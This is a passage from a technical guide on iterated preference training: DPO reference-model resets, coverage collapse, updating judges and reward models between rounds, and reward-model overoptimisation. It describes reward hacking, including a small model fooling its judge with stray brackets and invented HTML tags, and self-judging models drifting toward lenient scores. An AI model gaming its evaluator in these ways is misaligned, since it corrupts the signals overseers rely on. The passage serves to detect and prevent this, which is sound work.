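loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−margin))].

The expression in square brackets is the policy's predicted probability that the chosen answer wins, so the loss is small when this probability is high.

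Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3. The policy now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference gives it, and the rejected answer about one-twentieth. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is about 0.47. If the team now replaces the reference with the current policy, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0. The loss goes back up to ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the policy's answers haven't changed.

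The strength of a pair's push on training is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^margin). This factor is 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. A reset raises it to 0.5 in both cases, which makes the push from the pair with a margin of 4 about 28 times stronger.

The renewed push can correct a real shortcoming. Suppose the original model gave the rejected answer e^8, or about 3,000, times the probability of the chosen one. Training that widens the difference in log-ratios to 5 gives a positive margin, but the policy still makes the rejected answer about 20 times more likely. A second round that adds another 5, measured from the new reference, makes the chosen answer more likely. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that this situation is common. They trained a Mistral 7B model with β at 0.1, and the reward formula then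 ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but the model gave the better answer a higher probability in only 49.5% of the held-out pairs.

The drawback is that the loss no longer limits the total distance from the original model. If each round widens the difference in log-ratios by 5, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one grow about 148-fold per round and more than 3 million-fold over three rounds. The loss still starts each round at 0.69, regardless of how far the model has already moved. With a fixed reference, the third round would start at a margin of 1.0, where the gradient weight has dropped to 0.27.

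The same effect appears in the best possible policy. In each round it is the reference multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled, so if the rewards stay the same, T rounds with resets lead to

original model × e^(T × reward/β), rescaled.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that T rounds with a penalty of β, updating the reference model after each round, reach the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/T. For example, ten rounds at 0.1 reach the same policy as one round at 0.01.

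If the scores differ between rounds, they add up in the exponent, and so do the scoring errors. Suppose a judge overrates one kind of answer by 0.2 points every time. With β at 0.1, each round multiplies that answer's odds relative to an equally good one by e^2, or about 7.4, and three rounds multiply them by about 400. Errors that raise an answer's score in one round and lower it in the next would partly cancel. Wilson and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors within a batch therefore also applies across rounds.

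### Fixed, soft and hard updates

A team can keep the reference fixed, replace it outright from time to time, or move it gradually. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, compared these options in a method called TR-DPO (for "trust region"). A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ training steps. A soft update happens at every step and averages the two models' weights:

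new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.

With α at 0.6, one of the best settings reported, the original model's share of the reference falls to 0.4^5, or about 1%, after five steps. A soft update can therefore phase out the original model much faster than a hard update every 512 steps.

Their argument for updating the reference model starts from the fact that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same margin as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the policy has become less likely to write the chosen answer. In practice, the probabilities of both answers usually fall during DPO training, and the lost probability goes to text that appears in no pair and that nobody has scored. As the margin grows, the loss curve flattens, which they think makes this shift hard to reverse. Resetting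 the reference model makes the curve steep again. In a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the training data, and both kinds of update reduced this.

With Llama 3 8B, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 18.2% for ordinary DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. The gains were smaller when training started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, with 40.3% for ordinary DPO, 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard ones. Results for Pythia, an older family of open models, were mixed. Soft updates won more comparisons than they lost against ordinary DPO on both tasks at 2.8 billion parameters, but they lost to it on both at 6.9 billion. The best interval between hard updates also differed widely, at 512 steps for Pythia and 32 for Llama 3.

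Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared models at equal KL divergence from the original. The methods produced answers of similar quality at small divergences, but the models with updated references were better at large ones, so the extra distance did not simply reflect damage. GPT-4 was the evaluator throughout. Every run used a fixed set of preference pairs, so these experiments did not test a self-improvement loop.

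The DICE experiments show why fresh data matters. Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr for a second round on its old preference data, without generating new answers. Its win rate fell from 13.4% to 5.0% with a fixed reference model and to 4.6% with an updated one, so updating the reference didn't prevent the drop. Llama 3 stayed roughly level or improved slightly in the same test, so reusing old data doesn't always cause such a drop.

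Resets have produced larger gains in reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for the human judge, which let them measure the true score directly, and a smaller reward model trained on its labels guided the policy. They used a variant of GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Resets raised the win rate against human-written reference summaries from 62% to 78% for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, from 69% to 76% for one with 2.8 billion, and from 54% to 70% for a small Qwen model. A larger Qwen model stayed at about 82%. TR-DPO performed almost the same as ordinary DPO on all four models.

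Lowering β also weakens the penalty, but no value of β matched the resets for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, so the path training takes to the final policy seems to matter too. Ackermann and colleagues think the benefit comes late in each cycle. After the reward levels off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles in a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. The reward model also predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately in that region. Resetting as soon as the reward stops rising would miss this phase.

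On general instructions, resets kept their advantage only for the smallest model. Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed KL penalty. The evidence supports trying resets, but a team can't assume that they will beat a well-tuned fixed reference.

### Coverage collapse

A policy's average reward can rise while its chance of producing the best answer falls. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "coverage collapse" and measures coverage by the average number of attempts a policy needs to produce a top-scoring answer. A policy that produces one in 17% of attempts needs about six attempts on average.

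A small example shows how the number of attempts can grow. Suppose a policy gives the best answer (reward 1) 17% of the time, a decent answer (reward 0.9) 70% of the time and a bad answer (reward 0) 13% of the time. The average reward is 0.80. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, adjusts each answer's internal score by its probability times its lead over the average:

- best answer: 0.17 × 0.20 = 0.034
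- decent answer: 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.070
- bad answer: 0.13 × (−0.80) = −0.104

The decent answer gets twice the boost because it comes up much more often. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises to 0.82, but the best answer's probability falls from 17.0% to 16.9%.

The decline here is tiny and soon reverses, but Huang and colleagues construct a case in which it is extreme. The original model produces the best answer about once in six attempts, and training drives that probability close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. The reward then plateaus because the policy hardly ever produces the best answer and so can't learn from it. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the target gets closer to the optimum. This happens even with exact gradients, so larger batches would not prevent it.

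A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent it either. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much, and a weak penalty restrains the policy only after most of the damage has occurred. The same objection applies to DPO variants that generate fresh answers but keep the original reference.

Resets let a team use a strong penalty without holding the policy at its starting point. In the example, with β at 1, the target for the first round multiplies each probability by e^reward and rescales. The best answer goes from 17% to 20%, the decent one from 70% to 74%, and the bad one from 13% to 6%. The target is close to the current policy, so a modest amount of training can reach it, and the next round continues from there. If every round gets close enough to its target, then after T rounds the average reward is within

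β × ln(2C) / T

of the best possible, where C is the original model's average number of attempts. For most prompts, every policy along the way also produces a top-scoring answer at least half as often as the original did.

"Close enough" is a strict condition. With C at 6 and ten rounds, the theorem allows each round to miss its target by a KL divergence of only about 8 millionths of a nat, and the coverage guarantee then holds for at least 72% of prompts. Practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round. The complete guarantees for particular algorithms also assume a simplified model that learns on top of fixed features, and they treat each answer as a single choice rather than a sequence of tokens. The theory is a good reason to combine resets with a stronger penalty and more training per round, but its guarantees don't cover any existing loop.

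Resets also can't bring back what the policy has lost. If the policy now gives the right answer once in a million attempts, sampling four answers to each of a few thousand prompts will almost never produce it, and a reset makes the damaged policy the new starting point. Resets can't add answers the original model never gave, either.

The theorem also defines the best answer as the one with the highest reward, regardless of what assigns the reward. If the judge marks 45 km/h as the right average speed, resets would preserve the policy's ability to produce 45 km/h as its answer.

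### Guidance during generation

Besides updating the policy's weights, a team can change how the policy chooses tokens as it writes and use the resulting answers as training data. If a reward model can score unfinished text, the team can multiply each token's probability by e^(reward/γ) and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller γ gives the reward more influence.

A contrast between two models can take the reward model's place. Substituting the DPO reward, β × ln(policy / reference), into that rule gives

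ln(guided probability) = (1 + w) × ln(policy probability) − w × ln(reference probability) + a constant,

where w is β/γ. With w at 0 the policy writes as usual, and larger values exaggerate whatever training changed. Take the earlier yes-or-no question, where training moved the policy from 50% to 90% for yes. With w at 1, the odds of yes go from 9 to 1 up to 81 to 1, or almost 99%. If yes is the wrong answer, guidance makes the mistake more frequent.

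*RFG* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in tokens in any order. For LLaDA-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, guidance raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 81.0% on school maths, from 37.8% to 39.3% on competition maths, and from 51.9% to 54.2% on basic Python tasks. A version of the model trained with 405 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning scored 80.9%, 37.5% and 52.3%. Guidance needs no training, but it runs two models at every step.

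Chen, Xu and colleagues did not train on the guided answers, so their results don't show what happens over several rounds, but the algebra gives some indication. If the policy equals the reference times e^(reward/β), then guiding whole answers with w at 1 gives the reference times e^(2 × reward/β), which is also what a second round with a reset would produce if the scores stayed the same. In ordinary language models, token-by-token guidance only approximates this. A team that trains on guided answers can therefore skip a round of scoring, but it gets no new evidence about which answers are good, and it doubles the strength of the first round's errors.

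Guided answers are probably more useful as the chosen answers in preference pairs than as the rejected ones. Rejected answers should contain mistakes the policy actually makes, and ordinary samples show those best. An anchor should check the guided answers before they enter the training set, because a high guided probability shows only that an answer continues the direction of the last update.

### What to log and when to keep the original reference

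A team should save the original model even if it no longer uses that model as the reference. The KL divergence from the current reference returns to zero at each reset, so a team that logs only this number can mistake a large drift for a series of small ones. The team can track the total drift by measuring the divergence from the original model after every round, on the same prompts.

The chosen and rejected log-ratios should also be logged separately, because the DPO loss alone doesn't show whether a growing margin comes from the chosen answers becoming more likely or from both answers becoming less likely. It is also easy to log the average difference in length within pairs, which exposed the length bias in DICE, and the share of prompts on which the answers' scores tie, which shows when the judge can no longer tell them apart.

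To detect coverage collapse, the team needs problems with an answer key and many samples for each one. If accuracy on a single attempt rises while the share of problems with at least one right answer in, for example, 64 attempts falls, the policy is losing right answers it used to find. The size of the gradient is also worth plotting. In one run by Ackermann and colleagues, it rose as a small model learned to fool its judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. They warn that a policy could also settle on wrong answers in a flat region of the reward, where the size of the gradient would not reveal the problem.

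Keeping the original reference makes sense when the judge or reward model is reliable only on text like the original model's, or when there is no anchor to show whether moving further is an improvement. It also makes sense early on. While margins are around 0.5, a reset strengthens the push by only about a third, which is little to gain for giving up the link to the original model. (Zelikman and colleagues kept that link in another way, by restarting the policy itself from the original weights each round.)

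A reset is most justified when the margins have grown large, the next round will use freshly generated answers, and neither the anchor score nor the many-sample score has fallen. The team should also let training continue for a while after the reward levels off, because Ackermann and colleagues saw the reward model become more accurate during that period.

Before trying resets, a team can lower β and keep the reference model fixed. Liu and colleagues got their best results with β at 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, well below the usual 0.1. At 0.005, the first model got worse and the second stopped producing usable text, so a team should lower β in small steps.

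## Updating the judge or reward model between rounds

The judge or reward model that scores the answers can go out of date as the policy changes, and resetting the reference model doesn't update it. If a few rounds of training bring every answer in the bread-dough example up to a score of 5, the judge's scores can no longer produce a preference pair, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A reward model rarely gives exact ties, which can be worse, because small differences in its scores keep steering the policy after they stop reflecting quality.

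Updating the judge between rounds requires new labels and risks evaluator drift. How well this works seems to depend mostly on where the labels come from.

### Fresh labels from outside the loop

People are the safest source of new labels, as in the weekly retraining by Bai and colleagues. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this process at a small scale in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, so its score was treated as the true score.

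Wolf and colleagues compared the options for three choices that a team has to make in every round. In each of their four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter model marked the better answer in each pair. A small reward model learned from these labels, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds, and one ran with four.

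The first choice was which preference data to train the reward model on: the newest comparisons only, all comparisons so far, or a constant-size sample from across the rounds. Using all the comparisons worked best, most clearly when the policy was between 50 and 200 nats from its starting point. Most of the benefit seems to come from having more labels rather than from mixing old and new ones, because by round four the full dataset was four times as large as the others, and the constant-size sample did only slightly better than the newest data alone. All three options prevented the worst failure, in which the true score falls below zero. In round one this happened once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, but in round four the score stayed positive even at large distances.

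The next choice was whether to use only the newest reward model or combine it with earlier ones by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, no combination clearly beat the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked much better, and by round four both came close to the results from pooled data.

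The last choice was where the policy should start each round, and restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable option. A policy that continued from the previous round overfitted again in round two and did not recover. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though each new reward model had been trained on its latest answers. Wolf and colleagues blame the long training, which left the continuing policy with too little variety in its answers. Policies trained on the same kind of sampled data improved every round if they restarted from the original model. Starting from a weighted average of the last round's initial and final weights also led to improvement on average, but runs that had overfitted badly did not recover.

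This result shows that a better reward model may not repair a policy that has already overfitted to a worse one. That is a warning for teams that reset the reference model and keep training the latest policy, as the previous section discussed. It doesn't refute that approach, because the KL penalty here was tiny. With β at 0.0001, moving 200 nats lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points, whereas the theory behind resets requires a strong penalty.

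The gap between the proxy and true scores narrowed from round to round, but gains flattened after three rounds, and every option still showed some overfitting after four rounds. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the process will converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if training a policy against it, labelling that policy's answers and retraining would produce the same reward model. The known proof that repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model assumes that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

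The experiment shows what updating can achieve with good labels, but real annotators disagree and make mistakes, and the policies developers care about are far larger. Like the weekly retraining, the loop depended on new outside labels in every round.

### When the judge supplies its own labels

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the judge changed only as a side effect of training the policy. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the judging directly. One Llama 3 8B model writes answers, grades them, and acts as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own gradings of the same answer. The winning and losing gradings form a preference pair. The first two of the four rounds trained both answering and judging, and the last two trained only answering.

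The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control. The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. On 170 pairs where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the original model agreed with it 56.0% of the time and the final model 57.4%, a difference of two or three pairs. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last through the later rounds.

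The judge became more lenient. When two gradings gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, so by the second round nearly every such pair trained the judge to give higher scores. When each round's judge graded answers from the original Llama model, the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. The model that wrote these answers never changed, so the increase came from more lenient grading.

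Leniency alone need not do harm, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the preference pairs unchanged. But when scores cluster near the maximum of 5, the judge has less room to separate a good answer from a better one. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports this problem, along with the meta-judge's growing preference for whichever grading it read first.

Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, illustrates the process with a toy experiment. There are only 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality that the judge never sees. The policy and the judge are small neural networks, and the judge starts out ranking the outputs roughly correctly. The experiment provides little evidence about how large language models behave, but Sarr could calculate the true quality and the judge's accuracy exactly at every step.

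1. In the first iteration, the policy finds better outputs, and its true quality rises sharply. In most of the five runs, it hardly improves after that.
2. By the third iteration, the policy produces almost the same output every time.
3. The judge now updates on a tiny part of the 4,096 outputs, and its ranking of the whole set gets worse.
4. The judge's average score for the policy keeps rising to the end.

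Sarr then tried several ways to keep the judge accurate. The last column gives the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| How the judge changes | Final true quality | Judge's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Updates after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Never (frozen) | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Several judges, with their scores averaged | 1.75 | 0.48 |
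| Returns towards its starting state at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Updates once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Updates once per ten, with some true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Corrected with true labels throughout | 2.21 | 0.99 |

The frozen judge kept its accuracy, but the policy ended up hardly better than with the drifting judge. Updating the judge more slowly helped, and adding a small set of true labels helped a little more. The main effect of averaging several judges was to remove one bad run. For the partial remedies, Sarr tried several settings and reported the best one, which a team that can't measure true quality could not choose in the same way.

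### Labels that follow from how an answer was made

A loop can avoid relying on its own verdicts if it produces pairs in which one answer ought to be better. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, did this for a judge of text about images. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model described an image, then rewrote a description with planted errors, such as a wrong number or colour. For questions with short answers, they treated the majority answer as the better one. The judge compared the two answers in both orders and trained on its own reasoning whenever it preferred the one expected to be better both times.

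Over four rounds, the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of this kind, rose from 38% to 54%. On the safety questions of a second test, it rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, probably because none of the planted errors involved harmful content. A judge trained this way learns to catch the errors that someone thought to plant. The filtering has a similar weakness, because a pair contributes no training examples if the judge never reaches the right verdict on it. The method therefore does not correct the judge's most consistent blind spots.

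Other loops also generate their own tasks. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes questions and another answers them. A majority vote replaces the answer key. Training uses the questions that the second copy gets right only some of the time. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero as "ungrounded" and adds human-written examples to guide the questions.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use neither votes nor a judge. A proposer model writes a question and a hint, and the policy answers with and without the hint. DPO then treats the answer written with the hint as the better one. The proposer's reward, apart from penalties for long hints and repetition, is

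δ = average over tokens of ln(probability without the hint / probability with the hint),

where the tokens are those of the answer that the policy wrote without help. If the policy gave each token a probability of 50% without the hint and 25% with it, δ would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

A large δ means the hint made the original answer less likely, but this can happen even when the original answer was right. On the average-speed question, a hint to take the midpoint of the two speeds could turn a correct 40 into 45, and DPO would then train the policy to prefer 45. G-Zero keeps only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, which removes the most drastic changes but doesn't check correctness. Its theoretical guarantee includes an error term for wrong labels, so the guarantee is useful only if the answers written with hints are better most of the time.

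### J-Zero

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train three models in turn. The Challenger writes tasks and earns more reward when the Solver does badly on them, with penalties for repeated or malformed tasks. The Solver trains on the tasks where its scores vary most. The Judge, a reward model, scores the Solver's answers and learns in each round from equal numbers of two kinds of pairs.

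In a role pair, both models answer the same task, and the Solver's answer is labelled as better because the Challenger has not been trained to answer. In a subtask pair, the Challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. This combined answer is labelled as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. Neither label depends on the Judge's scores.

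The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. The checkable tests cover maths, general reasoning and following exact instructions. Other language models grade the open-ended tests.

| Method | Checkable tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. A version of J-Zero with a frozen judge kept up with the full method for three rounds and then levelled off. It still achieved about 82% of the full method's gain on the checkable tests and 60% on the open-ended ones. Updating the judge produced the rest of the gain, and it mattered more on the open-ended tests, which have no answer key.

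Chu and colleagues say that the Solver had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. That would explain why progress stopped, but it fits less well with their finding that a frozen judge with 3 billion parameters led to a better open-ended score, 19.6, than one with 8 billion. Updating the smaller judge raised the score to 22.3, so updates helped at both sizes, but a larger judge did not necessarily mean a higher limit. The gains also depended on the policy. With a small Llama model as Challenger and Solver, J-Zero raised the open-ended average only from 17.0 to 17.3.

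#### How often the labels were right

To check the labels, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model outside the loop, compare the two answers in every pair used to train the judge. They showed Claude each pair in both orders and excluded ties from the analysis. Claude agreed with 87.9% of the role labels in the first round, but agreement fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder and both models struggled with them.

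Claude agreed with only 21.1% of the subtask labels in the first round. Splitting a task helps only if the Solver can handle the parts, and at first it often could not. Agreement did not pass 50% until round four, and it later reached 70–80%.

With equal numbers of each kind, only about 55% of the first round's labels were right. The wrong subtask labels all taught the judge to prefer combined answers that were usually worse. Wilson and colleagues found that errors that push in the same direction do far more damage than random ones. Even so, the subtask pairs helped over the whole run. Removing them lowered the combined average by 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for removing the role pairs. It might work better to start with role pairs alone and add subtask pairs once an outside check finds most of them correct, but Chu and colleagues did not test this.

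Results on RM-Bench, a separate test for reward models, suggest that the judge did not learn to reward long, elaborate answers. This was a possible worry because combining several partial answers may tend to produce them. The judge's overall accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, and most of that improvement came on pairs where the better answer has the plainer style, for which accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%.

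#### Does J-Zero need no data?

In the method Chu and colleagues describe as self-evolution "from zero data", the loop generates all its own tasks and labels, but the judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an off-the-shelf reward model already trained on a large, curated collection of preferences. That starting point may account for much of the result, since the version with a frozen judge beat R-Zero and G-Zero without any new preference labels.

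Chu and colleagues also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training. For every method, they stopped when the average on either group of tests began to fall and kept the checkpoint just before the decline. J-Zero was still improving when their training budget ran out, so the rule mainly affected where R-Zero and G-Zero stopped. A team without those benchmarks would have had trouble telling whether to stop at round two or round ten.

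The open-ended scores also need some caution. J-Zero's largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, from 6.2% to 28.6%, where the grader was Qwen3.6-27B, from the same family as the policy. That affects all the Qwen results, so the order of the methods may still be right even if the gains are inflated. J-Zero is good evidence that updating a judge can keep a loop improving for longer, but it doesn't show that a loop can do without human preferences.

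### Expert labels in DeepSeek's proof checker

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, repeatedly updated its judge while training a model to write mathematical proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so the company trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored the first set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

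This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that weren't there. The mathematicians therefore graded a sample of its critiques too, and those grades were used to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. After its assessment was added to the reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy. The meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, so the figure may be somewhat too high. But it had been trained on expert labels, unlike the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding.

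As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labels to keep up. People supplied them at first, with the verifier pointing out possible flaws. In the last two iterations, an automatic procedure took over:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times, independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times, and a majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
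3. If enough valid analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a 1.
5. The team discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Repeated analyses help catch flaws that the verifier detects only some of the time. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that twenty independent analyses all miss it is 0.8^20, or about 1%. But if the verifier can never detect a certain kind of flaw, twenty analyses are no better than one, and the faulty proof enters the training data with a perfect score. A shared blind spot is a real possibility because the policy started from the verifier's weights in every iteration. An expert should therefore check both the unclear cases and a sample of the proofs that scored 1.

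Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure. Experts also graded the system's best proofs, judging its solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad complete and giving it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. These results reflect the whole system, including a very large search for proofs, so they don't show how much the verifier updates contributed.

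### Changing the criteria but not the judge

A team can also keep the judge's weights fixed and change its grading criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model to compare answers two at a time on individual criteria, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training adds criteria one by one. The newest counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

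Comparisons can separate answers that would all have scored 5 out of 5, and new criteria can produce different scores where the old ones no longer did. The frozen judge cannot drift, but it also doesn't get better at spotting errors. If the policy writes the criteria, they may be trivially easy to satisfy. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) addresses this risk by also scoring each answer against a fixed rubric from an outside dataset.

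Even good criteria can omit qualities that matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training made answers to medical and scientific questions more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, even when a strong verifier applied the rubric.

### A procedure for updating a judge

Before the first round, the team should save a copy of the judge and set aside a few hundred answers with reliable outside labels. This fixed set should include examples of every important kind of error, and nobody should train on it. If one model acts as both policy and judge, the saved copy is especially important, because otherwise the team can't undo a change to the judge without also undoing the change to the policy.

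#### Collecting new labels

New labels should cover the newest policy's answers and come from people or executable checks where possible. The team should keep the earlier labels and add the new ones to them, because Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling labels. They also trained each new reward model from the same initial checkpoint, which keeps one round's mistakes from passing directly into the next judge's weights. Training takes more compute as the pool grows.

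If the labels depend on how the answers were made, as in J-Zero, the team should check the labels on a random sample of each kind of pair in every round. In a sample of 200 pairs, labels no better than chance would often be between 43% and 57% correct, so the team should leave out any kind of pair whose accuracy isn't clearly above that range. J-Zero's subtask pairs would have failed this test in the first round and passed it later.

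The judge also doesn't need an update every time the policy changes. Slower updates worked better in Sarr's toy experiment, though the best interval for a real language model is unknown.

#### Comparing the old and new judges

The old and updated judges should both grade the fixed set and a newly labelled sample from the latest policy. The fixed set can reveal drift, and the new sample shows whether each judge can recognise the current policy's mistakes.

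In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a fixed set of 500 cases to track how accurately a model judged individual steps in maths solutions. Their 7-billion-parameter model was 92.8% accurate before self-rewarding began and 91.6%, 92.0% and 92.2% accurate after successive rounds. The largest change from the starting accuracy was six cases out of 500, so it is safer to say that the judge stayed about as accurate as before than to say, as they do, that it dipped slightly and recovered. The test used labelled steps from before the loop began, so it could not measure how well the judge handled the later policies' errors.

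The clearest way to compare the old and new judges is to look at the answers on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 42 of 500 answers, and the new judge is right on 30 of them and the old one on 12. Two equally good judges would split the 42 about evenly, and a result as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than 1% of the time. A split of 23 to 19 would be no reason to prefer either judge. The team should also compare false-positive rates for each kind of error, not only the averages.

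To separate better answers from more lenient grading, both judges should score both policies. The results might look like this:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| New policy | 4.0 | 4.6 |

If the team scored each policy only with the judge from its own round, it would report a rise from 3.9 to 4.6. Either judge alone shows an improvement of just 0.1, and the other 0.6 comes from the change of judge. The team should still check the 0.1 against an anchor.

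#### When to revert

The team should keep the old judge if the new one is less accurate on the fixed set or accepts more errors of any serious kind. If the new judge is just as accurate but gives higher scores, the team may be able to rescale its scores or rewrite its prompt instead of retraining it. Rescaling no longer works once many answers receive the maximum score, because it can't separate ties.

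If the judge's scores keep rising while the anchor score falls, the policy has probably overfitted. Replacing the judge may not be enough to fix this, as Wolf and colleagues found. The team should go back to the last policy that passed the outside check, or to the original model if none did. It should also discard the preference pairs that the faulty judge labelled, but it can keep the outside labels and use them to train the next judge.

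When people can't check enough answers, a panel of stronger models from other families can provide an extra warning of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gains in a weak verifier's scores did not carry over to the scores from such a panel. The paper acknowledges that the panel may still share some of the verifier's errors.

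## How training overfits to an evaluator

Overfitting begins with ordinary errors in the evaluator's scores. Picking the highest-scoring answers also favours answers that were scored too high by mistake. Wolf and colleagues could not fix a badly overfitted policy by giving it a better reward model, so a team needs to notice overfitting while it is still mild.

Suppose a judge scores five answers, and its errors average out to zero:

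| Answer | True quality | Judge's error | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 3.5 | +0.8 | 4.3 |
| C | 3.0 | +0.3 | 3.3 |
| D | 2.5 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| E | 2.0 | +0.4 | 2.4 |

The judge ranks B first, with a score 1.3 points above the average of 3.0. Only 0.5 points of that gap reflect B's true quality, and the other 0.8 is error. A is the best answer but loses because the judge underrated it.

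If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of the gain that is real is, on average,

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error),

as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When quality and error vary equally, half of the gain is real. Under these assumptions the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

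In practice it does fall, so some errors must be of another kind. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is fluent nonsense that the judge scores above everything else. A team that generates ten answers to each prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest will end up with nonsense on about 1% of prompts. With 1,000 answers per prompt the figure is 63%, and with 5,000 it is 99%. Reinforcement learning can produce the same result gradually, since each update makes high-scoring answers more common and moves the policy further from the text the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

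### The curves of 2022

To measure this, Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than people could affordably provide, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy's weights.

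Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d),

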